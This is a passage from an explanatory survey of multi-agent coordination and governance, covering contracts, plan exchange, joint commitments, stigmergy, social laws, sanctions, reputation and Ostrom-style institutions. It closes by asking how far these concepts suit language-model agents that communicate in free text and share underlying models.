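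Centres had to offer some deliveries together. If a lorry has two deliveries in the same distant town, dropping one saves almost nothing because the lorry still has to go there, but dropping both saves the whole trip. Some agents also received announcements faster than they could process them, so Sandholm had the agents ignore old ones. Bids were binding, but a centre's routes could change while it waited for an answer, so it sometimes won deliveries on which it now lost money. When each centre could have only one announcement and one bid pending, every centre's costs fell steadily, but the trading took more rounds.

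### Exchanging plans

Agents that have divided up the work can still get in each other's way. In partial global planning, which Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser introduced in the 1980s, each agent makes its own plan and sends other agents a summary of the main steps and their expected times. An agent that receives a summary looks for ways its own plan and the sender's affect each other. It combines the relevant parts into a partial global plan, which covers only some agents and some of their actions, and adjusts its own plan to fit.

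Suppose robot A plans to be in a narrow aisle from minute 4 to minute 6. Robot B plans to enter from the other end at minute 5 and leave at minute 7. Either plan would work on its own, but when the robots exchange them, they find that both would be in the aisle between minutes 5 and 6. If B goes first, A has to wait three minutes, until minute 7. If A goes first, B has to wait one minute. Both robots follow a rule that minimises the total delay, so A goes first, and B enters at minute 6 and leaves at minute 8. B then sends its new times to the packing agent waiting for its parcel, since the delay may affect that agent's plan.

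This works smoothly only if both robots apply the same rule to the same information. If A changed its route and the message arrived late, B would wait unnecessarily. Durfee and Lesser, in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, accept that partial global plans may be incomplete, out of date and inconsistent with one another. Their agents reach agreement where they can, and otherwise settle for plans that lead to satisfactory cooperation.

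*Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1994) recasts partial global planning as a set of separate, domain-independent mechanisms, called generalised partial global planning. Each mechanism responds to one kind of relationship between tasks. If two agents are about to do the same work, one of them drops it. If one agent cannot start until another has finished, the agent that must finish first commits to a deadline. A weaker version of this mechanism applies when an early result would help another agent but is not essential. Designers can add or omit mechanisms, which fits Decker and Lesser's premise that no single one is best everywhere.

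Exchanging plans can take many messages. If 1,000 robots each sent their plan to all the others, they would send 999,000 messages, and any change might set off another round. If each robot sent its plan only to the ten robots likely to cross its path, they would need only 10,000. Reading the plans also takes effort, which limits language-model agents too.

### Commitments and the duty to tell

A robot can rely on another robot's plan only if the other will keep to it or warn of a change. Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, argues that all coordination comes down to commitments, which are pledges to act in a certain way, and rules about when to reconsider them and what to do then. Jennings calls these rules "conventions", but "reconsideration rules" is a clearer name because they are unrelated to conventions like driving on the left.

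An outside observer cannot always tell whether agents are coordinating. Jennings borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park run to the same tree because it has started to rain. Dancers might make the same movements because the choreography requires it. Only the dancers are coordinating, because of what they intend. Theories of commitment therefore describe agents by their beliefs and goals.

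Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque first defined commitment for a single agent. An agent committed to a goal believes that it has not yet achieved the goal and wants to achieve it. It continues to want this until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

This isn't enough for a team. Suppose robots A and B have each committed to moving a crate that is too heavy for either alone. On the way there, A learns that the customer has cancelled the order. A no longer has a reason to move the crate, so it drops the goal and takes another job. B arrives at the crate and waits, turning down other parcels because it still expects A to come. A has broken no rule, because the definition doesn't require it to tell B.

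Cohen and Levesque's joint commitment adds the missing duty. The members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if:

- they mutually believe that the goal has not yet been reached;
- they mutually believe that all of them want to reach it;
- they continue to mutually believe that each has it as at least a "weak" goal, until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing.

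A joint intention is a joint commitment to do something together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately concluded that there is no point in going on and is trying to let the whole team know. If A and B are moving a crate together and A hears that the job has been cancelled, A can stop wanting to move the crate immediately, but it must tell B before leaving. Tambe's STEAM implemented this duty to inform the team in working software.

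Mutual belief is a very strong condition, because it requires A to believe something, believe that B believes it, believe that B believes that A believes it, and so on without end. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1984 that agents cannot reach this state if messages may get lost. A cannot be sure that B received the news of the cancellation until B acknowledges it, B cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. Builders have to settle for something weaker, such as one acknowledgement and a limit on how long to wait for it.

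In their 1990 theory of SharedPlans, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner try to define teamwork in terms of individual intentions and mutual beliefs. For each part of the plan, the members mutually believe that one of them can do it, intends to do it, and intends to reach the common goal by doing it. Jennings objects that this makes no sense when two agents lift a heavy object from opposite ends. Neither can intend to lift the object by lifting one end, because that works only if the other agent lifts at the same time.

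In Grosz and Sarit Kraus's 1996 revision of the theory, agents can start with an incomplete plan and work out the details as they go. Each member intends to do its own part and also intends that the others succeed in theirs, which gives it a reason to help them and avoid interfering. Jennings illustrates why the second intention matters with an orchestral musician who intends to play every note correctly but also to make the visiting conductor look ridiculous. The musician intends to play one part but hardly shares the intention to perform the symphony.

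Jennings objects that Cohen and Levesque's definition fixes one set of reconsideration rules. If commitments and rules were kept separate, a designer could have one agent that never gives up and another that drops a goal whenever something better comes along. In an earlier model, Jennings had teams commit to a plan as well as a goal. If the robots' route to the loading bay is blocked, they still have to move the crate, but they should tell each other and find another route. Jennings reports that this model led to a high degree of coordination in managing an electricity network, even in very unpredictable situations.

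Many mechanisms fit Jennings's description. In the contract net, for instance, an award creates a commitment and a termination message ends it. But Jennings considers only agents that can reason about coordination, so the description doesn't cover ants, which coordinate without making commitments.

### Marks in a shared medium

A blackboard is a common store of information that several programs can read and write. In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from the 1970s, separate programs proposed syllables, words and phrases. Each wrote its guesses on the blackboard and reacted when something it could use appeared there. The word program worked the same way whichever program had supplied the syllables, so the builders could replace one program without rewriting the others. A scheduler chose which program ran next.

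Stigmergy works similarly, but the marks are spread over an environment, and agents usually notice only those close to them. As Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2006), in *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS*, recount, Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the idea in 1959 after studying termites, whose work stimulates other termites to work. Ants that find food lay a trail of a chemical called a pheromone on their way home, and other ants tend to follow it and add to it. Meanwhile the trail evaporates. A standard rule for how its strength changes at one spot is:

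τ(*t* + 1) = (1 − ρ) τ(*t*) + *d*(*t*)

τ(*t*) is the trail's strength at time *t*, ρ is the fraction that evaporates in each step, and *d*(*t*) is the amount that agents deposit in that step. Suppose a tenth of the trail evaporates and passing ants deposit 1 unit per step. The strength climbs towards 10, where evaporation removes as much as the ants add. If the food runs out and the ants stop depositing, the strength falls to 9, then 8.1, and after ten steps to about 3.5. Without evaporation, the trail would keep leading ants to the empty site forever, but if it evaporates too fast, it disappears before other ants find it.

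The same process can lead ants to the shorter of two routes without any ant comparing them. Ants that happen to take the shorter route get back sooner, so its trail is stronger when the next ants choose, and those ants' deposits strengthen it further. The feedback can also keep ants on a longer route, because a shorter one that opens later has no trail to compete with the established one.

Warehouse robots could use digital marks to avoid congestion. A robot that gets stuck adds 1 to a counter for that aisle, and other robots prefer aisles with low counters. After the blockage clears, the counter shrinks by a tenth every minute, so no robot has to announce that the aisle is open again. Some part of the software has to reduce the counter. *Towards next generation coordination infrastructures*, by Rodríguez-Aguilar, Sierra and colleagues, assigns this job to the infrastructure through which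 the agents interact. In other systems, such infrastructure enforces the rules of an auction.

Stigmergy scales well because each agent reads and writes only the marks at its own location. A robot in a population of 1,000 does no more coordination work per step than one in a population of ten. Storage depends on the number of aisles, and each aisle needs one multiplication per step. Agents don't need each other's addresses and can come and go without registering.

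Nobody can guarantee the outcome when a population of agents organises itself. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues report that designers therefore adjust the rules through repeated simulation. Methods that let robots divide tasks using only what they sense locally are hard to design, which *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot systems* attributes to a lack of tools for analysing them.

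### How the four families compare

In 2014, Lesser and Corkill complained that the newer mathematical frameworks for coordination left out behaviour researchers had observed since the field's early years. Because there is no common theory, the comparison below is qualitative except for the number of messages sent in a population or team of *n* agents.

| Family | Messages | What agents must know | When something fails |
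|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and auctions | Per task, one announcement, up to *n* − 1 bids, an award and a report | Their own costs and a common language for tasks | The manager can announce a failed contractor's task again |
| Plan exchange | Up to *n*(*n* − 1) per round, far fewer among neighbours | Others' plans and how these affect their own | Agents act on outdated plans until the next exchange |
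| Commitment | Few until something changes, then *n* − 1 to tell the team, plus acknowledgements | The common goal, who the partners are and what they believe | Partners learn of problems that a working agent detects |
| Shared medium | None directly between agents | How to read and leave marks | Losing a few agents matters little, but losing the medium stops coordination |

In the table, each announcement counts as a single broadcast. If the manager has to write to each agent separately, the contract net needs up to *n* − 2 more messages per task.

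Different failures also need different precautions. The duty to tell partners helps when A learns of a cancelled order, but not when A's battery dies, because A can no longer send anything. B therefore needs a time limit after which it treats silence as failure. A contract net has a similar problem when a manager crashes, since the manager's contractors may finish their work and have nobody to report to. When robots coordinate through marks in a shared medium, a dead robot stops adding marks but may still block the aisle.

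## How are rules of conduct designed, stated and enforced?

Agents that coordinate by bidding, exchanging plans or keeping partners informed have to send messages every time they get in each other's way. Social laws avoid many of those messages by setting some rules in advance, such as keeping to the right of the aisle.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, argue for social laws using the example of a plan to fill a building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program separately. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every interaction and revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. Letting the robots settle each conflict as it arose could be just as bad, because they might negotiate at every step or overload a central controller with requests. A social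 law is a compromise that takes some options away from each programmer but lets them count on certain behaviour from everyone else's robots.

A law can also be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop robots from reaching their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore look for "useful" laws. A social law is a set of constraints, each a pair (*a*, φ) that forbids action *a* in every state where condition φ holds. For example, a constraint might forbid entering a junction when another robot reached it first. The designer also picks out the "focal" states that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law.

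Their main example is a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and two robots in the same cell have collided. Robots that cannot sense each other can avoid collisions by all following one route that visits every cell and returns to its start. They move constantly at the same speed, so none catches up with another. But to reach the cell just behind it, a robot has to go all the way round, which takes 999,999 steps on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

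Robots that can see the neighbouring cells can do much better. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid. Its rows alternate between running right and left, and its columns between running down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. Inside the blocks between the streets, robots follow a fixed route with compulsory waits. A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a remainder that becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. On the large grid, a trip of 1,000 steps would take about 3,000 plus the remainder. The robots still choose their destinations and the order in which to visit them, and they never negotiate.

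This guarantee holds only if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*, which suggests a few dozen robots on a grid of a million cells. For up to almost *n* robots, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a stricter circuit on which a robot reaches any single goal within 4*n* steps.

### How hard it is to find a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a program could find a useful law from a description of the agents, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed law is fairly easy, but finding one can be as hard as finding a robot's shortest route through many targets. The search is hard because bans affect each other. One action may work only if the law forbids another, which an agent may need for a different journey. Thirty possible bans give 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, or more than a billion.

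The problem becomes manageable if few transitions are possible in each state, the number of focal states is fixed, and agents can move between focal states using short plans with a predictable course. It is also manageable if an agent's state splits into separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. The designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts, so a slow search may be acceptable. If the designer does not know the agents in advance, the agents may have to arrive at a convention themselves by trial and error.

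### The case for minimal laws

Many different laws may be useful for the same system. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) argue for choosing a minimal one, meaning that no other useful law allows everything it allows and more.

They illustrate this with robots that move between stations on a ring. A law that makes every robot always move clockwise prevents collisions, but on a ring of 100 stations a robot needs 99 steps to reach the station just behind it. Their minimal law only bans a robot from standing still if another robot is immediately behind it, and from moving backwards unless the two stations behind it are empty.

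Suppose robot B is one station ahead of robot A. B may not wait or reverse, so it must move on, and A can safely stay or follow. If B is two stations ahead, it may not reverse, because A might be about to enter the station between them. Every robot may always move clockwise, so it can still reach every station. A robot with enough space behind it can now step back instead of going all the way round.

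A minimal law leaves robots more flexible. They may acquire new goals after the designer has finished, and an unnecessary ban might prevent them from achieving those goals. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz add that a less restrictive law may be easier to enforce. However, their minimal law works only if robots can see two stations behind them, whereas a robot needs no sensors to keep moving clockwise.

They therefore consider simplicity as a rival criterion. A law is simpler if agents have to distinguish fewer situations to follow it. On a country road, a complete ban on overtaking is more restrictive than a ban on overtaking when another car is coming, but it is safer at night for a driver with poor headlamps. How far a designer should go towards a minimal, or least restrictive, law depends on how reliable the agents' sensors are. Finding a minimal law can also be hard, since even deciding whether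 a law would remain useful without one particular ban is NP-hard.

### Writing rules that agents can break

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys. That is reasonable if one firm builds all the robots, but Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational. For example, a robot that jumps the queue at a junction saves time as long as the others still give way. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) recommends designing the law so that complying is in every agent's interest, which requires a model of what every agent wants. The designer of an open system rarely has such a model, and so must plan for disobedience when writing the rules.

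Such norms usually take the form of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. If O(*a*) means that an agent must do *a*, then a prohibition on *a* is O(not *a*), and in the simplest logic an agent has permission to do anything that no rule prohibits.

Software needs to know more than the duty itself. Here is a complete norm for an auction house:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A buyer accepts a seller's offer |
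| Duty | The buyer must pay the agreed price |
| Deadline | One day after acceptance |
| Sanction | The buyer owes an extra 10% and may not bid again until it has paid |

If a buyer accepts an offer of €500 at noon on Monday, the duty to pay begins then and ends when the buyer pays. If the money hasn't arrived by noon on Tuesday, the buyer owes €550 and cannot bid. The rule needs a deadline because otherwise a buyer that never pays could always claim that it was about to.

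Some rules also have to state whose actions have official effect. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) distinguish between what an agent can physically do, what it has permission to do, and what it has the power to do, where power means the ability to change an official fact. When a gatekeeper declares an applicant a member, the applicant becomes one, but the same declaration from anyone else has no effect. An agent may have a power without permission to use it. In one version of their rules, a gatekeeper has the power to expel any member but has permission only once the member's sanctions reach a set level. An earlier expulsion would still take effect, but the gatekeeper would have broken a rule.

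### Preventing violations or punishing them

Regimentation makes a violation impossible, as when a warehouse gate stays shut for unregistered robots. Enforcement detects violations and punishes them, for example by using a camera to record robots blocking an aisle and fining their owners.

Regimentation removes the need to detect and punish violations, but it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as the robot with a dying battery. It also works only on actions that pass through something the designer controls. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) illustrates this with software that checks agents' commands to a building's heating. The software can block a command that it predicts would make a flat too cold, but the flat may still get too cold if a prediction is wrong or something disturbs the system. Because the software controls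 only the commands, somebody still has to watch the temperature. The building also needs a safe default setting for when the software refuses a command.

Ghoroghi also notes that each approved command uses up some of the building's spare capacity. If the software approves requests in the order they arrive, agents have a reason to rush to claim capacity before others do.

### When punishment deters

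Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a rule, the probability of detection is *p*, and the sanction costs the agent *s*. If it keeps the gain even when caught, it can expect *g* − *ps* from breaking the rule and 0 from complying. Complying is better when

*ps* > *g*

The probability of detection depends on every step between the violation and the sanction. Suppose the gain from a violation is 10, and a monitor inspects 20% of cases and identifies half of the violations in them. The probability of detection is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the sanction must exceed 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 to deter the violation. A sanction of 50 would be too small, because the violator would lose only 5 on average.

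Under the formula, a monitor can reduce its work by inspecting very rarely and punishing very harshly. With inspections in 2% of cases, a sanction above 1,000 would deter just as well. One problem is that an agent cannot lose more than it has. If it owns only 60, the probability of detection must exceed one sixth, so the monitor has to inspect more than a third of cases.

Wrongful convictions are another problem, because they weaken deterrence and do more harm as sanctions rise. Suppose an inspection wrongly convicts one in ten of the innocent agents it covers. Complying now carries a 2% risk of punishment, and the condition becomes (0.1 − 0.02)*s* > 10. The sanction must exceed 125, and at that level innocent agents lose an average of 2.5 each time they comply.

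The calculation also assumes that agents weigh gains against risks and estimate *p* correctly. A high *p* will not deter an agent that believes nobody is watching. *Institutional AI*, which tests sanctions on language-model agents in a simulated market, calls detecting violations a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where a monitor can see only some of what happens.

### An auction house in software

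Electronic institutions combine prevention with the tracking of duties. In Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, the example is a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Four elements define the institution:

- The roles are trader, buyer, seller and trade manager.
- Scenes are separate activities, each with its own group of agents. Traders gather in a meeting room, and trading rooms hold the auctions.
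- Admissible messages are those that an agent in a given role may send at a given point in a scene. After a round of bids and offers, for instance, the rules can allow buyers to accept only the lowest offer.
- Transitions connect the scenes and determine who may move where. A trader that goes from the meeting room to a trading room becomes a buyer or a seller on the way.

A trade manager opens a trading room when enough traders want the same commodity. The auction cannot start until the room has the minimum number of agents in each role, and several auctions can run at once.

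AMELI, the software that runs the institution, gives every participant a "governor", and the participant can communicate only through it. A buyer's governor passes each bid to the scene manager, which checks it against the rules and the current stage of the auction. If the bid is valid, the scene manager records it and sends it to the intended recipients' governors. If not, the buyer's governor reports the failure. In one run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid €18 for zero units. The scene manager rejected the bid, so no other trader received it.

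Payment is different because software cannot make a buyer willing to pay. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records the debt as a duty and removes it when the buyer sends the payment message. AMELI therefore prevents improper messages but not unpaid debts, so the designer has to decide what should happen when a buyer does not pay.

A stranger's agent can take part just by opening a channel to its governor and using the agreed message format. The owner can change the rules by loading a new description of the institution, without reprogramming AMELI. AMELI's main limitation is that it can check only the messages that pass through it. Two buyers who agreed elsewhere to keep their bids low would still send only valid messages.

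### Reputation and cheap identities

Agents can also enforce norms without a central authority by remembering who broke them and refusing to deal with those agents again. If they share what they remember, a cheat loses business with agents it has never met. Ghoroghi describes reputation as the institutional memory that makes large anonymous societies workable. Reputation also helps agents avoid incompetent partners, who may be honest and still do bad work.

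Suppose a seller earns 2 from each honest sale and could gain an extra 10 by cheating once. If every buyer would hear about the cheating and stop buying, the seller does better to stay honest as long as it expects at least six more sales, worth 12. Buyers can therefore deter cheating without the power to fine anyone. But the threat is weak against a seller about to leave the market, and false reports can ruin an honest seller.

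Reputation works much less well when new identities are cheap. If the seller can return under a new name for a fee of 1, cheating costs it 1 instead of 12, and it can cheat again next week. A punishment tied to a name can't cost an agent more than replacing the name would. The same limit applies to the fine of 100 calculated above if an agent can abandon its account and the debt with it.

The market could charge newcomers more than 10 to enter, or buyers could pay them less until they have proved themselves. Either measure makes taking a new name expensive, but it also penalises honest newcomers. *Institutional AI* cites a proposal to give agents permanent identities based on cryptographic keys that others cannot forge. Such a key prevents one agent from impersonating another, but an owner could still create a second key. Somebody therefore has to tie keys to owners or make new keys expensive.

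### Ostrom's principles as executable rules

A shared resource such as a reservoir gives each user a reason to take too much, because the user keeps all of the extra water while everyone bears the cost. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that managed such resources themselves, without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central authority. Ostrom identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. Pitt and colleagues turned six of them into rules that a computer can execute:

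| Ostrom's principle | Rule for the agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A gatekeeper admits members, and only members can make valid requests |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A "head" allocates the resource by a method that can change with the supply |
| A say for those affected | Members vote on the method, and the head must announce the true result |
| Accountable monitoring | A monitor, who must also be a member, reports the resource level and any excess taking |
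| Graduated sanctions | Repeat offenders face heavier sanctions and eventually expulsion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A member can appeal, and a successful appeal reduces its sanction and offence count |

The remaining two principles are that outside authorities respect the community's right to organise itself, and that small communities can form layers within larger ones. The model has no outside authority that could interfere, and Pitt and colleagues left out the layers.

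The rules are written in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events start and end the periods during which facts hold. Suppose a member asks for 60 units, receives a ration of 50 and takes 60 anyway. The monitor's report raises the member's count of offences from 0 to 1, and the head can then raise the member's sanction level to 1. Only members at level 0 have the power to make requests, so this member's requests would have no effect until the head reset the level.

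In the simulations, 100 members and 20 outsiders drew on a pool that held at most 10,000 units. Each member asked for an average of 50 units in 90% of time steps, so together they requested about 4,500 units a step. The supply changed every 50 steps and sometimes fell to 3,500 units or less, so the members had to adjust. In some runs, half of the members might take up to 20% more than their allocation. The institution barred offenders from making requests for five steps, then ten, then fifteen, and then expelled them.

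Whether sanctions meet the deterrence condition here depends heavily on the monitoring rate. A member that takes 60 units instead of 50 gains 10. If sanctioned, it cannot make requests for five steps and loses about 5 × 0.9 × 50 = 225 units. When the monitor checks 10% of members in each step, the expected loss is 22.5 units, which exceeds the gain. When it checks only 1%, the expected loss is 2.25 units, which is too small to deter. But each check uses 50 units from the pool, so the higher rate uses 500 units per step, more than a tenth of what the members request. The simulated members do not make this calculation, but they may become more compliant after serving a sanction.

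In the first experiment, every member obeyed, but half of the outsiders stole from the pool. Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times. With close monitoring of outsiders but no allocation method, the pool ran out after about 140 steps, when the supply dropped from high to moderate. An allocation method with only light monitoring of outsiders did no better. With an allocation method and close monitoring together, about a fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long. Even when all members obeyed, an institution therefore needed both.

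Pitt and colleagues conclude from the full set of experiments that the principles help institutions last and keep their members, and are necessary and sufficient for this. The first conclusion is plausible, but "necessary and sufficient" is too strong for simulations of one kind of resource. The monitor never made a false report, and the designers had programmed the members to respond to sanctions. A harder test would use agents that learned to hide when they took more than they were allowed.

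Members who can vote on rules could also vote to abolish the monitor. Ostrom therefore distinguished between everyday rules, the rules for changing them, and the rules about who may decide at all. Each kind is harder to change than the one before. Ghoroghi proposes a test for which rules need this protection. The designer compares the worst harm that could follow from letting the agents present change the rule with the worst harm that could follow from being unable to change it quickly. The first harm often falls on people who are absent. A building's agents might then be free to vary the heating schedule from day to day, but not to lower the minimum temperature that protects next year's tenants.

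## How far do concepts made for hand-built agents fit language models?

The researchers who designed auctions, commitments and social laws for software agents could usually assume that a message had one meaning, that an agent's goals were explicit in its program, that a norm was a formula software could check, and that agents with different owners ran different code. None of these assumptions is safe for language models. Some of the older results still apply because they concern only what agents do, not how they decide to do it.

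### Messages

In the 1990s researchers developed two standard languages for agents, KQML and FIPA-ACL. Both draw on speech-act theory, the philosophical idea that people use sentences to do things such as asking and warning. Someone who says "The window is open" may be reporting a fact, asking someone to close it or warning of the cold. To avoid this ambiguity, a FIPA-ACL message has a label, called the performative, which marks it as a request, a statement or some other act. In an example from *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), a buyer that wants the price of item 66A sends the shop's agent a message labelled "request". A buyer that runs on a language model can write "Find out how much item 66A costs!", and the shop's model will work out that this is a request.

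Agents that communicate in free text don't need the common vocabulary that the formal languages required. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) lists the effort of maintaining such vocabularies as one reason the older frameworks struggled to find users. But free text can be ambiguous. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues point out that "a car is coming" may be a piece of information or an order to get out of the way. AMELI, the auction-house software, could reject a bid for zero units because the quantity was explicit in the message. Software that checks free text must first determine whether a sentence is a bid.

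The formal language FIPA-ACL defined its 22 kinds of act by the sender's beliefs and intentions, so an agent following the standard could inform another only of something it believed. As Liu (2026) recounts in *The Civilization Framework*, Munindar Singh objected that outsiders cannot inspect an agent's beliefs, so nobody can test whether it follows the standard. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A buyer who accepts an offer to sell for €500 then owes €500, whatever the buyer believes. This definition works equally well for language models, provided that the acceptance is unambiguous.

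Current protocols standardise the format of a message but not its content. In A2A, a protocol for delegating tasks, agents advertise their abilities on standard "Agent Cards". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses such cards to run the contract net with language models. The steps are unchanged, but a bid now includes the bidder's confidence that it can do the job. A delivery robot could calculate its bid from its route, but a language model's confidence may be only a plausible guess, so a careful manager would compare it with the agent's past results.

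### Goals and commitments

Many hand-built agents store beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and a programmer can add a belief that stays until something revises it. Bădică and colleagues consider what happens when a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive. The model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, and the next user gets the old answer. An external memory can hold the new fact, but the system has to retrieve it at the right moment.

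In the hand-built design, an agent's beliefs directly influence which plan it chooses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can predict what its partner will do but fail to act on the prediction. Researchers therefore cannot infer a model's behaviour from the beliefs it expresses.

A model's response to a wrong claim can also depend on whether it sees the claim before or after settling on its own answer. Liu tested one leading model on 53 questions, over 1,908 trials, and showed it wrong claims from another AI. When the model had little means of checking, it adopted the wrong claim in 54.2% of cases if the claim came first, and in 31.6% if it had already settled on an answer. With full means of checking, it adopted a claim that came first in only 4.2% of cases. Liu calls the results exploratory, and the prompts for the two orders differed in length, which may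 explain part of the gap. Still, a designer who wants reliable agents would do better to give them ways to check claims than to rely on message order.

An agent in a joint commitment must remember what it promised and tell its partners before giving up. For a language model, a promise is a sentence in a conversation that may end or grow too long to fit in the model's input. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that models alone don't guarantee that commitments persist. They propose storing commitments separately and having software add the relevant ones to the prompt each time the agent makes a decision. They would also expand a role such as "caregiver" into a persona description with values, responsibilities and boundaries, because the label alone gives the model too little guidance. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test it.

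Liu goes further and treats a person rather than an agent as the party to each promise. When an engineer's laptop goes to sleep, the agents on it stop but the engineer's projects continue. If a lasting ledger records what the engineer's agents have promised, any later agent can take over the work.

Older designs could also build coordination into the environment. Bădică and colleagues describe a shared document with a "lock section" operation that stops two agents editing the same passage at once. A language-model agent might instead announce "I will now summarize the meeting notes", and the others would infer that they should leave the notes alone. This fails if another agent starts before it reads the announcement. Classical theory has much to offer on agents that act at their own pace, but builders of language-model systems mostly have the agents take turns or run separately in parallel.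 La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that dealt with agents acting at their own pace, though one list of papers in the field has more than 1,400 entries.

### Norms

Bădică and colleagues give a typical classical norm, O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, which obliges agent A to pay a fee if it enters the park. Software can check whether A entered and whether it paid. A language model's norms come from its training and from instructions such as "always respect user privacy". These norms can cover situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but they have no definite test for a violation, and two models may understand privacy differently.

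Calculating what would deter a violation is also harder, because the condition *ps* > *g* requires a figure for *g*, the agent's gain from breaking the rule. In many experiments, the researchers supply *g* themselves by telling the agents that they are in a public goods game and what the payoffs are. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) contrasts this with a procurement agent whose firm has told it to "get a good deal", and which also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Nobody has attached a number to either aim, so the firm would have to try out sanctions and observe their effects.

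The sanction may not reach the agent either. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that builders typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so the agent no longer exists when a later penalty is due. The owner can still be fined, and can change the prompt or switch to another model. Regimentation avoids this difficulty because it blocks forbidden actions regardless of how the agent was trained.

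### Many owners, one model

Theorists of open systems expected agents built by different people to work differently internally. Today thousands of firms can run agents on the same model, each with its own instructions. These agents have different owners and goals but share much of what determines their decisions.

Sharing a model can make coordination easier. In the driving game, two copies that each choose Left with probability 0.9 match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for two agents that toss coins. Ten such copies all choose Left about 35% of the time, whereas ten coin-tossers almost never all choose the same side. But a shared preference does harm when agents need to make different choices, as when ten robots all favour the same one of ten equally good aisles and block it.

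Voting also relies on differences between agents. Suppose five judges answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The majority does better than any one judge because when one judge is wrong, the others are often right. If the judges are identical copies that always err together, all five vote the same way every time, and the majority is right 70% of the time, just like a single judge.

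Real copies fall in between. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) models judges who all give one common answer with probability χ and otherwise answer independently. The accuracy of five such judges is 0.7χ + 0.84(1 − χ), which is 77% when χ is one half. The judges might also share a blind spot. Each could be right 80% of the time on four questions in five but only 30% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%.

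| How the judges err | Majority of five | Majority of a very large number |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| With one common answer half the time | 77% | 85% |
| With a shared blind spot | 79% | 80% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% |

Adding judges removes independent errors but not shared ones. On the blind-spot questions, it makes the majority vote less accurate, because when each judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority of a large panel is almost certain to be wrong.

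A standard formula converts *N* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 judges with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent judges. This equivalence applies to how much the vote share fluctuates and doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In the table, judges who give a common answer half the time have a correlation of 0.5, while those with the blind spot have a correlation of only about 0.19. Yet the majority of a very large group is right more often in the first case, at 85% against 80%. A builder therefore needs to know which questions the copies fail on together, as well as how often they agree.

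### How alike the models are

Repeated answers from one model are not very independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to represent individual voters and ran each model five times per voter. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation for the worst-served group of voters.

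How independently copies of a model answer depends on the task. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of up to 30 copies of small models. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model had an agreement score of about 0.97 before they communicated, where 1 is complete agreement. On maths problems with open-ended answers, the score was 0.51, though it rose once the copies saw each other's answers. These scores include agreement on correct answers, so they overstate how often the copies err together. Of the remedies tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on a team's diversity.

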